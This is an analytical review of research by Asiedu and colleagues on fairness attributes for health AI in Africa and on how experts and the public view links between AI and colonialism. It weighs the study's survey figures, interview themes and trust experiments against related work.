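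They also acknowledge that fixing the axes in advance could have kept new ones from emerging, though they say no other axis stood out in their analysis. Yet one expert answer they print, from a policymaker in Malawi, lists people with albinism, pregnant women, people with mental health disorders, refugees and prisoners. Some of these fit under disability or country of origin, but pregnancy and imprisonment are not among the sixteen axes. Pregnancy can change what counts as a normal test result, so a developer checking a diagnostic model would have good reason to compare its errors for pregnant patients and others. The public questionnaire also had rows for body type and for genetics and existing illness, two of the health-specific attributes that the team left out of the 2024 list.

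## The interviews on colonialism, and what later work adds

Colonial history was one item on a long list in the ratings, but Asiedu and colleagues also asked experts and members of the public about colonialism directly. The difference between the two groups' answers is the paper's main result. In video interviews, 16 of 28 experts said that the history of colonialism affects the use of AI in former colonies. Far fewer members of the public saw a definite connection between AI and colonialism.

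| Answer | Experts (28) | Public (672) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 57% | 9% |
| Maybe | 7% | 36% |
| No | 36% | 55% |

South Africans were the most likely to see a connection, with 61% answering "yes" or "maybe". The combined figure for the other four countries comes to about 41%.

In their abstract, Asiedu and colleagues write that experts "generally expressed a shared view" that colonial history is relevant. That description is generous, since more than a third of the experts said no. In the results section, they describe opinion in both groups as divided, which fits the numbers better.

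### What the experts said

The interviewers asked each expert whether colonial history affects the use of AI in health, and then about the challenges, benefits and dangers that come with it. Three researchers separately picked out phrases about colonialism that seemed relevant or interesting and grouped them under short labels called codes. They then discussed the codes and combined them into themes. Asiedu and colleagues had chosen the topic in advance but drew the themes from the answers. They don't report how often the three researchers agreed, or how many experts raised each theme.

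One theme in the expert interviews was that colonial rule had left countries poor and dependent on their former rulers, so outsiders control the data and the tools. A public health specialist living in France said that through such tools "our Colonial Masters still have a hold of us". A Nigerian doctor said that British colonial medicine at first protected British officers from tropical diseases, and that the colonisers took an interest in Africans' health only when they needed African workers. As a result, the doctor said, Nigerians wonder who really benefits when foreigners arrive with a health project.

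Another theme was the inequality that colonial rule left between ethnic, religious and language groups. One participant said colonial powers had favoured five or six of Zambia's 72 ethnic groups, and that people still find it easier to introduce technology in the better-educated regions. Some of the best hospitals in Malawi and Zambia grew out of Christian missions. The specialist in France said that "technology in general is English-speaking driven", which could help Nigeria and Kenya move faster than Senegal and Ivory Coast.

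One problem with using colonial history as a fairness attribute is that it usually has the same value for everyone in a country. The Zambian example suggests a way around this. A developer could compare a model's errors in the regions that colonial governments favoured with its errors elsewhere in Zambia. It would still be hard to separate the effect of colonial rule from that of education or income today.

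A second Nigerian doctor gave the most direct account of how colonial rule could bias a model. In this account, doctors learned certain habits from colonial-era teachers and passed them on. The habits affect how doctors treat patients, and "they seep into the data". A model trained on that data would have historical bias.

Some experts doubted there was any link, or thought the matter too complicated for a simple answer. An Ethiopian pointed out that Ethiopia was never a colony. A Kenyan public health specialist (P20 in the paper) said colonialism was long ago and "we can make our own decisions now". A Ghanaian machine learning specialist blamed poor leadership and corruption. Asiedu and colleagues attribute this theme to "a few experts", although ten said no and two said maybe.

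The point about Ethiopia tells us little about countries that were colonies. The doubt about leadership is more serious, but its strength depends on why the leadership is poor. One expert saw poor leadership as an alternative explanation to colonialism, but a South African participant saw it as a result of colonialism, saying that outsiders still control some African leaders.

P20 also appears under dependency, saying that "a few people might think" the West wants to use AI to colonise Africans again. This is compatible with P20's other statement, since P20 was describing a fear that other people might have. But the two quotations show that readers cannot infer an expert's answer to the main question from the theme a quotation appears under. The Ghanaian critic of poor leadership is a similar case. In the March 2024 preprint, Asiedu and colleagues also quoted this person on former colonies'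 economic dependency. The final version uses nearly the same words to summarise what "participants" said.

The last theme was what it would take for AI to benefit former colonies. A Kenyan policy specialist wanted developers to involve health ministries and local institutions from the start, because "building from scratch together with the communities builds trust". The same specialist saw one advantage in the colonial past, since many people already know English or French and would be easier to tell about a new tool. A Nigerian machine learning specialist thought a national database of viral infections could reduce illness and deaths. A Nigerian public health researcher was more skeptical, calling AI for social good a myth unless people first dismantle the existing systems for using data.

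### How large the gap is

The gap between experts and the public is 48 percentage points if only "yes" answers count, and 19 points (64% against 45%) if "maybe" answers count too.

The smaller figure is probably the better guide. *Nteasee* prints the full questionnaire, in which the public's middle option is "Maybe, there is somewhat of a connection", which is closer to a mild yes than to "I don't know". The experts answered in their own words and the researchers sorted the answers, so they could easily have counted an expert who saw some connection as a "yes".

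The sample of experts is also small. Even if the 28 had been chosen at random, a 95% confidence interval around 57% would run from roughly 39% to 74%. The low end is still far above the public's 9%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap in firm yeses. For "yes" and "maybe" together, the experts' interval runs from about 46% to 79%. Its low end is almost the same as the public's 45%, so the true gap on this measure could be very small.

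The two groups also answered different questions. Interviewers asked the experts whether colonial history affects the use of AI for health in former colonies, while the public answered the survey question "Do you see any connection between AI and colonialism?" The survey question is broader and should have been easier to say yes to, which makes the gap more striking.

The lead-in to the question probably had the opposite effect, encouraging experts to say yes, though there is no way to measure from the study by how much. In the *Nteasee* interview guide, the interviewer first tells experts that most African countries were colonised and that some people argue the effects still cause problems. Its questions on colonialism are almost word for word those in the 2024 paper, so the 28 experts presumably heard this introduction too. The public saw only a line about "perceived global power structures".

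Some of the disagreement may be about the word "colonialism". In the same public survey, 66% of respondents thought AI was likely to empower rich countries at the expense of sub-Saharan Africa, but only 45% saw even a possible connection with colonialism. So at least 21% expected rich countries to gain at Africa's expense but saw no connection with colonialism. Birhane would call that outcome algorithmic colonialism, but someone who uses the word only for rule by a foreign government would not.

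### Why the two groups might differ

In the published paper, Asiedu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Interviewers could ask follow-up questions, which may have produced more thoughtful answers than a survey would. Experts may also know the debates about colonialism in global health and AI and so care more about the subject.

If the first explanation is right, members of the public might move towards the experts' view after a long conversation. If the second is right, the experts' answers partly reflect a debate within their profession. That would make the answers weaker evidence of what Africans in general think, though it wouldn't make them wrong.

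A survey of researchers in training gives some support to the second explanation. DeCamp, Matandika and colleagues (2023), in *Decolonizing Global Health Research*, surveyed 61 people who had taken part in a US-funded programme of one-year research placements. Thirty-six were from the United States and 25 from low- and middle-income countries. Respondents rated the effect of colonialism on eight aspects of global health research, from very negative to very positive.

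The trainees from poorer countries were generally less negative than the Americans. Of these trainees, 64% said colonialism had a positive effect on how research collaborations develop, compared with 17% of the Americans. They were also more positive about its effect on which research questions get asked (48% compared with 14%) and on statistical methods (48% compared with 8%). The other five differences, including the one for global health research overall, were not statistically significant. With an alternative test, only the difference on collaboration remained significant.

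All the Americans had heard of the movement to decolonise global health, while five of the 25 other trainees had not. The group that knew the debate better was more critical, which fits the second explanation. But DeCamp and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. About 42% of the Americans said they felt guilty about having benefited from colonialism, compared with one person in the other group. Trainees from poorer countries may also have been reluctant to criticise because of cultural differences or their position in the programme. DeCamp and colleagues reject the conclusion that colonialism was "not so bad".

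They also surveyed the programme's mentors and found no such pattern. On every item, at least six of the ten mentors from poorer countries judged the effect of colonialism negative. This looks a little like the difference between Asiedu's experts and the public, in that senior people were more critical than others from similar countries. But ten mentors is a very small sample, and the questions were about research, not AI.

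### Whether people mistrust foreign AI

When Asiedu and colleagues recommend that developers plan for mistrust, they write that their study found "a general mistrust" of technologies from former colonisers. In their conclusion, they limit this finding to experts. Even for experts, the evidence is partly second-hand, because P20 described what a few people might think and the first Nigerian doctor described what Nigerians worry about.

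Asiedu and colleagues covered trust in much more detail in *Nteasee*, which they presented in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Its expert interviews lasted 90 minutes or more. The experts often traced mistrust of AI to colonialism, but they also blamed misunderstanding of the technology, a lack of transparency and the absence of anyone to hold responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Some expressed their own mistrust, including a young Kenyan doctor who worried that former colonisers would use AI to mine Africans' data.

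At least some of these interviews must be the same as those in the 2024 paper, because the first Nigerian doctor's remark about colonial self-interest appears in both papers in slightly different words. The interviews are therefore not an independent check on the 2024 paper.

The public was much more trusting than the experts' accounts suggest. Between 74% and 78% of respondents said they were likely to trust a health intervention that used machine learning or AI, depending on which term the question used. Most (72%) thought AI was likely to be a force for health empowerment in their country. But 47% were at least moderately concerned about AI in health care, and only 33% said they would still use a tool after learning that it was less accurate for some groups.

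Those questions did not specify who had made the AI, so they can't show whether people mistrust foreign AI in particular. An experiment in the same survey tested this more directly. Asiedu and colleagues described a company that wanted health data to improve a chatbot and might sell some of the data to third parties such as insurers. They told about half the respondents, chosen at random, that the company was HealthMax, based in the United States, and the rest that it was HealthMax Afrique, based in their own country.

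Both groups saw the project favourably, and positive ratings averaged about five points higher for the local company. The clearest difference was over privacy, which 56% rated a high or very high concern for the American company, compared with 46% for the local one. Ratings for data colonialism and exploitation did not differ significantly.

This is better evidence about mistrust than the interviews, because only the company's country of origin varied. It suggests that educated, online Africans are somewhat warier of a foreign company than a local one but do not see it as much more colonial. However, the United States never ruled any of the five countries, so a British company in Kenya or a Belgian one in Rwanda would have tested the claim about former colonisers more directly.

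The doctors among the experts were also more pragmatic than "general mistrust" implies. When the team described an imported diagnostic tool with known weaknesses, most said they would use it cautiously or test it first. A doctor in Mauritius said that all their software and devices already came from the United States or Europe. The doctors worried most about the tool's lower accuracy for African Americans, whom they considered similar to their own patients.

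These findings don't show that the public's trust is justified. In another part of the survey, respondents read a real chatbot's answer to someone with fever, headache, night sweats and vomiting. The answer listed flu, pneumonia, food poisoning and cancer, but not malaria, which a doctor in Ghana or Nigeria would consider early on. The chatbot still left out malaria when the patient was described as living in a village in the respondent's country. Yet 61% of respondents rated the first answer completely accurate, and 79% thought it included the right diagnosis. Asiedu and colleagues caution that these ratings measure how people perceived the answer, not its quality.

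In *Nteasee*, Asiedu and colleagues draw two lessons from the gap between experts and the public. The first is that policymakers should pay more attention to the public's views, because people do not necessarily share experts' ideas about data colonialism. The second is that the public needs more education about how AI can fail. These lessons are in tension, since the first treats the public's optimism as an opinion to respect and the second treats it partly as a lack of information. The malaria example supports the second lesson for medical accuracy, but it does not show whether people who see no link with colonialism also lack information.

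### Reception

Nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of the 2024 paper's methods or its comparison between experts and the public. In *Nteasee*, the team cites the paper as an example of growing interest in algorithmic colonisation and of work that adapts fairness to local conditions.
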